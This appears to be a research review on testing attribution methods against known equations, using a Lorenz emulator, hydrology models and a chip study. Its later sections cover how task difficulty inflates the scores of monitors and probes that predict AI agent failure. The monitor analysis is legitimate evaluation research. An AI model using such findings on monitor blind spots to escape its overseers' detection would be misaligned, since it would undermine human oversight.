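- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in its basic version, passes the output back through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it.

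The gradient on its own had an average correlation of almost zero. For example, if a cell's line is straight with a slope of 2, the contribution and the gradient are both 2 at a temperature deviation of 1. At a deviation of −1, the contribution is −2 but the gradient is still 2. Deviations are negative about as often as positive, so the gradient has the right sign only about half the time. The gradient is a good measure of sensitivity, which is a different quantity from contribution.

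Another version of LRP passes back only positive signals. In one example, it showed the Atlantic raising the output, although the Atlantic had lowered it. The benchmark exposed this error because the true map was available. A scientist who had only the network's map could easily have invented a physical explanation for a warm Atlantic.

The remaining gap between 0.8 and 1 must come from the network, even though the network explains 99% of the variance. If it had learned the true function, occlusion would be exact, because setting xᵢ to zero removes Cᵢ(xᵢ) and leaves every other term unchanged. Integrated gradients would also be exact, apart from small numerical errors. Mamalakis and colleagues expected some shortfall because the network only approximates the function. Correlation between neighbouring patches of ocean probably accounts for much of it, because the network can use one patch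 in place of another.

Accuracy still helped overall. For the linear regression, input × gradient had an average correlation with the truth of only about 0.55.

### Why interactions need more than one reference

A sum leaves out interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose the function is f = x₁ · x₂, the baseline is zero, and the case to explain has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so the output is 6.

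| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Input × gradient | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 |

All of these scores are correct. One more unit of x₁ would add 3 to the output, and one more unit of x₂ would add 2. Setting either input to zero would remove the whole 6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have to divide the 6 between the inputs, and they divide it equally. Knowing the full equation therefore does not determine a single true contribution for x₁, so a reference explanation has to measure the same quantity as the method under test.

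### The Lorenz-63 study

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a preprint that has yet to pass peer review, built matching references for a system with interactions. They used three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

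The variable x describes how fast the fluid turns over, while y and z describe temperature differences in the fluid. The constants are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Over time, the point (x, y, z) traces a path with two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings. A small nudge usually makes little difference while the point is circling within a lobe, but near the centre of the butterfly, a small nudge to x or y can send the point into the other lobe.

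The predictor is an emulator, a neural network trained to reproduce the output of the equations. It has three hidden layers. It takes the current values of x, y and z and forecasts their values 0.25 time units later, which takes the numerical solver 25 steps. It reached an R² of 0.9999 on test data. The researchers then compared explanations on a separate trajectory that was not used in training.

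The references come from the linearised equations. Take two paths that start a tiny distance (δx, δy, δz) apart. Subtracting one set of equations from the other and dropping products of tiny quantities gives

dδx/dt = σ(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (ρ − z)δx − δy − xδz

dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − βδz

Meteorologists call this the tangent-linear model. Following it for 25 steps from a given starting point yields nine numbers, Jⱼᵢ, each of which is the rate at which forecast variable j changes with starting variable i. Higgs and colleagues turned them into three references:

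| Reference | Formula | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Jⱼᵢ | Gradient |
| State-weighted | xᵢ · Jⱼᵢ | Input × gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · average of Jⱼᵢ between x′ and x | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

In the table, xᵢ is the value of starting variable i and x′ is the baseline. Weather forecasters have long used the sensitivity reference, but the other two references are new. None of the three uses the neural network.

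Higgs and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with these references at 500 points. One of their measures, magnitude correlation, shows whether an attribution is large where the reference is large, ignoring signs. It was 0.86 to 0.99 when the method and the reference matched, and 0.19 to 0.33 when they did not. Someone who chose the wrong reference could therefore conclude that a good emulator had learned almost none of the physics. The matched range excludes the positive-only version of LRP, which had also performed poorly in the sea temperature benchmark.

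Agreement in sign separated the methods less sharply, with scores of 0.90 to 1.00 for matched references and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones. Higgs and colleagues say the mismatched scores are fairly high because the Lorenz equations fix the signs, so all three references share them. This can't be quite right, because multiplying Jⱼᵢ by a negative xᵢ reverses its sign. The mismatched scores are also only 0.15 to 0.26 above the score of about 0.5 that guessing would give.

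Comparing an attribution with a matching reference computed from the known equations mostly tests the emulator, the network trained to reproduce those equations. The gradient method differentiates the network exactly, and its reference differentiates the equations, so any difference between the two is an error in what the network learned. Differences between integrated gradients and its reference have the same source, apart from numerical error. For the positive-only version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), much of the disagreement comes from the method itself.

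Even with the right formula, attributions depend on the baseline, so they are hard to check if the baseline isn't reported. When Higgs and colleagues changed the baseline for integrated gradients from the average state to a point at the far edge of the left lobe, the importance of all three variables fell to almost nothing near that point and grew towards the right lobe. They also cite a climate network that estimated the global temperature from a map. Its attributions highlighted the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was 0°C, but relative to the years 1850 to 1880 they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans as the regions that made 2022 warmer.

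### Why attributions can be worst where forecasts are best

The emulator's explanations agreed least with the physics inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. A calculation with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose the input stays within 1 unit of some central value, and the network's output is correct at the centre.

| Region | True slope | Network's slope | Largest forecast error | Attribution |
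|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | Wrong sign |
| Unstable | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% too small |

The forecast is 25 times more accurate in the stable region, even though the network gets the direction of the effect wrong there. Training rewards correct outputs, and where the output hardly depends on the input, many wrong slopes give nearly correct outputs. In the unstable region, a slope with the wrong sign would produce forecast errors of up to 20, so training would almost certainly remove it.

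Higgs and colleagues measured a related property called anisotropy, which is how much more the equations stretch a small nudge in the most sensitive direction than in the least sensitive one. It is high in the corridor between the lobes. For six of the seven methods, the error relative to the matched reference fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecast error rose with anisotropy, which rules out the explanation that the network had seen more data from the corridor and predicted better there.

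The rise in forecast error was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.23. These two results do not establish how forecast error and attribution error are related at individual points. The safer conclusion is that good forecasts in a stable region are weak evidence about what a network has learned. An assessor of an AI system could have the same problem with tasks that the system nearly always passes, because almost any account of why it passes would fit the record.

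A model's staying accurate after inputs are removed is also weak evidence that an attribution has identified the causes. In an air pollution study that Higgs and colleagues review, a small subset of the inputs accounted for about 80% of the relevance that LRP assigned, and a network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as the original. But the discarded inputs may have included causes that the remaining inputs were good proxies for.

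### The same check on real weather models

The Lorenz system is close to a best case for testing attributions because it has only three variables and its equations are known exactly. Weather models have far more variables, but many conventional ones come with an adjoint, a program that works backwards from a forecast to calculate how sensitive it is to each starting condition. Researchers can compare these sensitivities with the gradients of a neural network that forecasts the same weather.

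Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons, with opposite results. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) studied the cyclone Xynthia and found that its strengthening depended on the same narrow band of moist air in both a neural network and a physics-based model. Tian and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network, with a conventional model. GraphCast's forecast remained sensitive to conditions at the original location, when physically it should have been sensitive to conditions upstream, where the air had come from. It also overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. The gradients were numerically exact, so the errors came from what GraphCast had learned.

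### A predictor of when water models fail

The closest parallel to an AI assessor comes from hydrology. In *Interrogating process deficiencies in large-scale hydrologic models with interpretable machine learning*, Husic, Hammond and colleagues (2025) predicted where two simulations of American rivers would perform poorly. One, the National Water Model, forecasts floods hour by hour, and the other, the National Hydrologic Model, assesses long-term water supply. Both calculate streamflow from weather data using equations for processes such as evaporation, infiltration and runoff.

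The target systems here are the water models, and each river gauge is a task instance. The score is the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which compares simulated with observed flow:

KGE = 1 − √[(α − 1)² + (ρ − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α is the ratio of their standard deviations, and β is the ratio of their means. A perfect simulation scores 1. Scores have no lower limit, and the worst gauge scored −302.8. After discarding the lowest 5% of scores, the researchers trained a random forest to predict KGE at 4,383 gauges from 48 attributes of the surrounding land, including climate, soils, lakes and roads. The forest explained 47% of the variance for the National Water Model and 43% for the National Hydrologic Model.

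They then calculated interventional Shapley values for the forest. Soil water content ranked highest in importance, followed by aridity, evaporation and precipitation. Soil water content below 210 mm lowered the predicted score. Husic and colleagues conclude that the water models probably handle the storage and release of soil water poorly, especially in dry places. They also warn that the attributions are not necessarily causal.

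That warning matters here because the soil water figure is itself the result of a calculation, namely long-term precipitation minus evaporation and runoff. It overlaps with three of the other attributes that describe how dry a place is. Dry places could have low scores for several reasons:

- The model may store and release soil water incorrectly.
- It may leave out losing streams, which leak water into the ground as they flow. Husic and colleagues note that the current National Water Model can't represent them.
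- The score may penalise small rivers. If a simulation overestimates mean flow by 1 unit, β is 1.01 for a river with a mean flow of 100 but 2 for a river with a mean flow of 1. With β at 2, KGE cannot exceed 0, however good the rest of the simulation is.

An experiment on the water model could separate these explanations more easily than the forest can. A researcher would rewrite the equations for soil storage, recalibrate the old and new versions in the same way, and run both with the same weather. If soil storage is the problem, scores should rise at gauges with less than 210 mm of soil water and change little elsewhere. If leaking streams are the problem, the new soil equations should barely change the scores, but adding leakage should raise them. If the cause is the score's treatment of small rivers, switching to a measure based on absolute error should weaken the pattern without any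 change to the model.

Husic and colleagues did not alter either water model, but two studies they cite make the suspected faults more plausible. They cite Araki and colleagues (2025), who worked on a conceptual equivalent of the National Water Model, for the point that calibration with soil moisture data can reduce its errors in simulating soil moisture. Pasquier and colleagues (2022) drew artificial city channels into the flow grid by hand, with some success in simulating urban water. Testing the forest's attribution would also require measuring the effect of changes like these on both sides of the 210 mm threshold.

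The study also includes a partial check of another attribution. The National Hydrologic Model leaves out reservoir operations, whereas the National Water Model has a simple scheme for routing water through reservoirs. Lakes and reservoirs should therefore lower the National Hydrologic Model's scores more, and the Shapley values showed this pattern. But the two models also differ in resolution, time step and many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reservoirs the way changing only the reservoir scheme in one model would.

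### Feature importance compared with code

Brêda, Melsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictor Importance for Hydrological Fluxes of Global Hydrological and Land Surface Models*, studied five global water models. They trained random forests to predict each model's average outputs, such as evaporation and runoff, rather than its accuracy. The forests' R² was above 0.85 in every case. The researchers then measured how much each group of inputs reduced the forests' errors and compared the results with the models' documented structure.

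Slope, the steepness of the land, was a good test. It was important for predicting surface runoff in three models, JULES, HTESSEL and PCR-GLOBWB, and the documentation describes a role for it in all three. Slope had no influence in ORCHIDEE and SURFEX, which do not seem to use it for surface runoff. The researchers interpreted the code after seeing the results, so this was not a blind prediction, but the match is still encouraging.

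Land cover looked unusually important for evaporation in JULES, which misleadingly suggested that JULES relied on vegetation more than the other models did. Brêda and colleagues then gave the JULES land cover map to forests that predicted the other four models' evaporation. The map looked important there too, although those models had run with different maps, so its importance could not have come from the equations of JULES. The map's pattern happens to resemble that of climate, and the forests were using it as a substitute for climate.

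This swap is a placebo test that needs no access to the target system's code. If a forest predicting a target assigns importance to a feature that could not have influenced that target, at least part of the importance score comes from correlation.

The forests gave soil texture 15% of the importance for surface runoff in ORCHIDEE, about twice the next highest figure for soil in any of the models. A direct intervention also agrees with this ranking. Tafasca and colleagues (2020) had already run ORCHIDEE with different soil maps and found that surface runoff changed considerably, while the overall water balance barely changed.

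Brêda and colleagues assume that a forest with accurate outputs also has the same sensitivities as the model it imitates. The Lorenz emulator shows that this assumption can fail even when the emulator has an R² of 0.9999. The placebo and the soil map experiment therefore support the study's conclusions better than the forests' accuracy does.

### A network trained on orbits

Known equations can also test whether a network has learned a law, without assigning importance to its inputs. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits in the early seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that grows with the masses of two bodies and falls with the square of the distance between them:

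F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. A network could predict a planet's next position by continuing a familiar curve or by calculating something equivalent to this force. Its accuracy on ordinary orbits would not show which method it used.

The researchers first trained a network to predict trajectories, which it did very well. They then trained it a little further, on a small dataset, to predict the force at each point. They reasoned that a network given few examples has to fill the gaps from what it has already learned, so one that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extend the examples to the correct force law. Finally, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's force predictions, and the formula it found made no physical sense.

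*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained on as many as 20 billion tokens (small units of data). It also describes the result as a failure of gravitational forces to emerge in the network's internal representations. The force test can't quite establish that, because a network might contain information about forces in a form that a little extra training does not bring out. The test does show that predicting orbits accurately was not enough to make the network generalise as Newton's law would.

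### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

People can misread interventions as well as correlations, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose workings engineers understand completely, and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

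One method was the lesion, in which a researcher disables a part and observes what stops working. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, and some lesions stopped one game but left the other two running. These transistors carry out general operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that a particular game happens to need. A neuroscientist who saw this pattern might instead conclude that the chip had transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

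The lesion results correctly identified causes. Donkey Kong, for example, failed because a particular transistor was missing. But it would be a mistake to infer that transistor's function from the list of games that failed without it. Correlations in the chip's activity were also misleading, since some transistors switched in step with the screen's brightness but had no direct role in setting it. The researchers could recognise these mistakes because they could check against the chip's design.

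### When the equations are wrong

A reference explanation is only as accurate as its equations, and scientists' equations for natural systems are often wrong. They can also give correct results for the wrong reasons. Hydrologists call it equifinality when different models, or different settings of one model, fit the observations equally well. Suppose a valley gets 1,000 mm of rain a year and 300 mm leaves by the river. One model has 600 mm evaporating and 100 mm seeping into the ground, while another has 500 mm evaporating and 200 mm seeping into the ground. Both give the correct flow of 300 mm. If evaporation rises by 10%, the first model predicts a flow of 240 mm and the second predicts 250 mm. The flow record can't show which model's sensitivity to evaporation should be the reference.

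In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can prove that a numerical model of a natural system is true. Natural systems are open, so some relevant inputs are always missing or uncertain, and two errors in a model can cancel each other out. A match with observations supports a model to some degree but does not rule out competing models.

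This objection matters less when the target system is itself a set of equations. The Lorenz equations are a crude description of a real fluid, but they produced all the data that the emulator learned from, so they are the correct reference for it. Similarly, the code of JULES settles what JULES calculates, even where it is wrong about real forests. (A language model's code and weights are available to its developers too, but they do not provide a law at the level of its behaviour, so something else has to do that work.)

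Husic and colleagues' case is mixed, because the score depends on both the water model and real rivers. Changing the soil equations would intervene on the target system itself, and a higher score would show that the change affected its accuracy. But the new equations could still misrepresent the soil and improve the score by compensating for an error in evaporation. The experiment would therefore support the attribution as an account of where the water model fails, without proving that the new equations are physically correct.

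When a network predicts nature itself, as GraphCast does, and disagrees with the physics-based model, either could be wrong. The check is still useful for properties that any plausible physical model would share. For example, winds carry air from place to place, so a forecast should usually depend on conditions upstream, even if the physics-based model handles clouds badly. That model is a less reliable guide to the exact size of the moisture effect, but a tenfold disagreement would be hard to explain by its errors alone.

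Comparing several physical models helps to show which properties are well established. In all five models that Brêda and colleagues studied, precipitation matters most for total runoff, so if a network trained on real rivers ranked it last, there would be reason to doubt the network. The models differ on how much soil and slope affect the division of runoff between surface and underground flow, so a network could match one model and contradict another, and the comparison would not show whether the network was right.

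## Task difficulty as a confounder in predictors of AI failure

Nobody has equations from which to calculate a reference explanation for a language model's failures, but researchers can run the model again under the same conditions, which hydrologists can't do with a river. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Comparing those attempts holds the difficulty of the task fixed. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that most of the predictors they tested identified hard tasks but gave little information about individual runs.

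The distinction matters most for monitors of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, issuing commands to other software and reading the results. Its runs can be long and expensive, so developers want to stop or correct a run that is going wrong. This requires a monitor that can tell a bad run from a good run of the same task.

### Two tasks and twenty runs

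*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A predictor could give every run the failure rate of its task, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, without ever looking at a run.

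The AUROC compares each failed run with each successful run, so ten of each give 100 pairs. A tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC, computed over the runs of both tasks, is therefore 0.90. The within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task, is 0.50 because the predictor gives all ten runs of a task the same score.

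The two are related by a simple formula:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of all pairs that come from the same task. If task u has Pᵤ failed and Nᵤ successful runs, then w = Σ PᵤNᵤ / (Σ Pᵤ · Σ Nᵤ). In the Django example w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, so A_pool = 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

The share w of same-task pairs shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks, because each run is compared with more runs of other tasks. For one set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was 0.00068. If a predictor went from guessing on same-task pairs to ranking them all correctly, those pairs would add only 0.0003 to its pooled AUROC. Knowledge about the individual run would probably also help rank pairs from different tasks, so it could raise the pooled score, but a high pooled score is not evidence of that knowledge.

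Difficulty is a confounder here in the usual sense. A hard task makes failure more likely, and it also tends to produce longer runs with more error messages. A monitor that reads run length or error messages can then predict failure across a benchmark even if, among runs of one task, neither has anything to do with the outcome. (An assessor sees only the task, so its within-task AUROC is always 0.5. This is no defect in a predictor meant for use before the run starts.)

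### Repeated runs of AI agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for this effect in public records of agents that had attempted the same tasks several times. When they compared runs within a task, they also kept the model the same. Their own predictors used features from the opening turns of a run, such as message length, error words, repetition and the variety of tools used.

| Runs | Target systems | Difficulty oracle, pooled | Early predictor, pooled | Early predictor, within task |
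|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,036 on coding tasks (SWE-agent) | Three Llama 3 models | 0.945 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 67,074 on coding tasks (SWE-rebench) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.974 | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| 6,727 in ten domains (LiveClawBench) | 17 models | 0.894 | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

The SWE-agent figures are for predictors given five turns of a run. The difficulty oracle scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task on its other attempts. It does not use the run itself, yet it outperforms every predictor that does. Its pooled scores are as high as the 0.85 to 0.94 that developers of failure predictors have reported, but within a task it scores 0.500.

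If the oracle counts a run's own outcome in its task's failure rate, the outcome helps to predict itself. Leaving the run out fixes this but misranks runs within the same task. In the hard Django task, each failed run has eight failures among the other nine runs, while the one successful run has nine, so the successful run is scored as riskier. This ranks all 18 same-task pairs in the example wrongly and lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81. The researchers therefore leave the run out for pooled scores and use the plain failure rate within tasks.

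Leaving the run out of the task's rate matters when there are few attempts. On tau2-bench, a test of agents in areas such as retail and telecoms with about four attempts per task, the median AUROC was 0.954 with the plain rate and 0.855 with the run left out. The lower number is fairer, and it is still high for a score that ignores the run.

Monitors built by other groups did no better early on. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting the outcomes of agent runs, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so all of its predictive power at that point must have come from the task. Its within-task AUROC on the SWE-rebench runs stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. The researchers also rebuilt a monitor called Automata and matched its published pooled result on complete runs (0.806 against 0.799), but its within-task AUROC after one turn was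 0.507.

An agent's activations might contain information that its visible behaviour lacks. To find out, the researchers replayed runs by two open models that had each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times, and trained linear probes on activations from after one, three, five and ten turns. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, close to the chance level of 0.5. The method itself worked, since the probes scored 1.000 when the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome. The activations also contained plenty of information about the task, including which software project it came from. For one of the models, the researchers estimate that they would usually have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, so a weaker early signal could still exist.

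Within-task AUROC also leaves out a lot of data, because it can be computed only when a model has both succeeded and failed at a task. Only 22% to 41% of the model–task combinations in these records meet this condition, and the share depends partly on the number of attempts. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time will show both outcomes in 65% of records with ten attempts but in only 27% of records with three.

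### Reasoning problems, and a second confounder

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in models that reason at length before answering a mathematics problem. An earlier study had reported that a probe could predict from the first four tokens of the reasoning whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. That study had one attempt per problem, so w was zero and every comparison was between different problems.

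Bulut rebuilt the probe on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the same probe scored 0.496, and it stayed at chance at all ten points he checked, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token, which suggests that the probe was detecting information about the question that faded as the model wrote.

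He also tested how much a predictor adds to what the question alone reveals, which is useful when repeated attempts are scarce. On held-out problems, a baseline using the problem's difficulty level, topic and wording and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so this small experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit.

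*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader check, with four models, three benchmarks and 32 attempts per question. Its correctness probes' average scores on the three benchmarks ranged from 0.66 to 0.72 for comparisons between attempts at different questions, and from 0.51 to 0.55 for comparisons between attempts at the same question.

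Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, had a different kind of data. Seven models had each attempted 500 software issues once. A comparison within an issue is then between two models, and this brings in a second confounder, the ability of the model. Shi and Assunção tested how well several scores ranked the 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20:

| Score | Pooled | Within issue |
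|---|---|---|
| Share of 16 other models that failed the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Overall failure rate of the model | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Predictors that read the run | 0.624–0.630 | 0.604–0.610 |

The predictors' 0.60 is higher than the within-task results from repeated runs but lower than the 0.72 that model identity gets alone. To test whether the predictors were mostly recognising models, Shi and Assunção isolated the pairs in which the generally stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded. A predictor based on the run itself should rank these pairs correctly more than half the time. The predictors scored about 0.42, so they tended to favour the stronger model even though it had failed. Adding the predictors' scores to issue difficulty and model identity barely changed the pooled AUROC (−0.001 in one typical case).

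This is weaker evidence about monitors in general than the repeated runs are. The predictors were fairly simple text models that were given neither the issue nor the model's name, and their pooled scores were far below the best published ones. The study also had only one attempt per model, so it can't directly compare a model's good and bad runs. It does show that holding the task fixed is not enough if the target system varies.

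### Evidence that some runs are predictable

Some runs give early signs of failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues limited their analysis of the SWE-agent records to the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, so that every comparison used the same runs. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On complete runs from one of the two open models, behavioural features reached 0.656. A monitor called FailFast–RestartSmart reportedly reduces token use by 15% to 20%, but it raises no alarms during the first 20 steps. It is trained on successful and failed runs of the same task, and it also receives information about the agent's progress on tests. Its results therefore don't conflict with a lack of early signals.

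Failures of weaker agents also seem easier to predict. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC correlated at −0.66 with capability. It was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual figures are noisy because the 17 models supply only 1,000 same-task pairs in total, or about 60 each. But the Llama models show the same trend on much more data, with 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter version after ten turns and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter version. If the trend continues, tests on today's weaker agents will overstate how well monitors work on stronger ones.

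Bulut found exceptions to his null result in three of the 22 problems. In each, a probe fitted to that problem separated successful from failed attempts after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. The model rarely failed these problems. In two of them, the failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. He et al. also found an exception. For one model on grade-school arithmetic, the probe scored almost as well within questions (0.62) as across them (0.63).

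High scores for early prediction in other studies are harder to interpret. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) treats the sequence of a model's activations as a path through space and uses the path's position and speed over the first 20% of tokens to predict whether the answer will be correct. The AUROCs were 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

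The 20% mark may be a problem because its position is unknown until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a similar rule had inflated Automata's AUROC from 0.566 to 0.630 because it let the final length leak into the prediction. Masoomi and colleagues avoid this in a second test that stops at 64 tokens, and the scores remain high (0.88, 0.80 and 0.84).

Difficulty is a more likely explanation. The 86 questions consist of 43 from the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and 43 from the hardest, with three attempts at each. The largest model got 124 of 129 attempts right on easy questions and 62 of 129 on hard ones. Pairing each of its 186 successes with each of its 72 failures gives 13,392 pairs. A score based only on whether a question was easy or hard would rank 8,308 pairs correctly, tie on 4,774 and get 310 wrong, for an AUROC of 0.80. The same calculation gives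 0.78 for the smallest model and 0.84 for the middle one, where the path gave only 0.77. For the other two models, the path's advantage over this score could come from finer differences in difficulty or from the run itself. Masoomi and colleagues kept the questions in their training and test sets separate, but a predictor could still learn what hard questions have in common. They call their per-question scores only descriptive, because most questions had the same outcome on all three attempts.

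Bulut checked other studies that had predicted correctness from activations, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, and found none that reported a question-only baseline for predictions made during reasoning. One compared attempts at the same problem, but only with probes that read the whole attempt. The reported signals could therefore come from difficulty, though Bulut's check doesn't show that they do.

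### When a difficulty signal is enough

Many decisions come before the run, when there is only a task to go on. One is routing, which means choosing which of several models should handle a request. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a linear probe for each model in a group to predict success from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Their router then picks the model i with the highest value of

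p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ

where p̂ᵢ(x) is the predicted chance that model i will answer question x correctly, ĉᵢ is its expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the user cares about cost. A question that a cheap model will probably get right goes to the cheap model.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a harder contest with only 30 questions, it matched the best accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it settled on one cheap model that was already as accurate as the expensive one, so a developer could have made the same saving by testing both models once, without any probes.

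The probes got worse as the target system reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% over the same range. A small neural network probe scored 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still held some information that a linear probe couldn't extract. A company that routes with linear probes would need to retest them whenever it changes the reasoning settings.

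Shi and Assunção's router gained much less. It picked the model most likely to solve each software issue, regardless of cost, and solved 0.41 percentage points more issues than the best single model, which is well within the margin of error. The two results are compatible. If the same tasks are hard for most models, knowing a task's difficulty helps to avoid overpaying for easy tasks but seldom identifies a better model for a hard one.

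Difficulty can also guide how much effort to put into each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With two million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks with a good chance of success relative to the tokens they needed solved 162 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. An ideal policy that was given every success rate in advance solved 173. The 162 somewhat overstates how well the first policy would do without prior information, because it was given each task's average token use and started with another model's results on the same tasks.

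Some signals support both kinds of decision, at different times. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied how confident a model is in each token it writes. For all five models they tested, average confidence separated easy from hard questions better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The signal about difficulty appeared early in an answer, and the weaker one about correctness was concentrated near the end. They therefore used early confidence to decide how many answers to generate and late confidence to weight the answers in a vote. Compared with an unweighted vote over 256 answers per question, this cut token use by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

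### Interrupting a run

A monitor that stops runs early has to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail on the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added an early monitor to their budget policy, the number of tasks solved fell by between 0.6 and 4.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In their simulations of monitors of varying quality, stopping runs after five turns began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they tested had scored 0.50 to 0.55.

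These thresholds depend heavily on the setting. On the SWE-rebench tasks, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of two to ten million tokens. The replay also covers only one intervention, stopping a run. Stopping can't make a failing run succeed, and it wastes a good run if the monitor is wrong.

Restarting could do that if the alarm goes off for failures that a new attempt is likely to fix. In the Django example, nine of the ten failures are on the hard task, where a new attempt succeeds one time in ten, and the other is on the easy task, where a new attempt succeeds nine times in ten. An alarm based on difficulty catches the nine failures that a restart would rarely fix and misses the one it would probably fix. Shi and Assunção make this argument with a similar example, and note that restarting from scratch after an alarm added only 0.2 percentage points in the FailFast experiments.

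Interrupting an agent can also make it fail more often. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. The critic's pooled AUROC was 0.936 on tasks it had not seen. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning message. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. An agent running on GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points.

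Vasudev and colleagues explain when intervening helps with a short calculation. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a trial on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, with r = 12% and d = 56%. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the critic should help, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best result was a gain of 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

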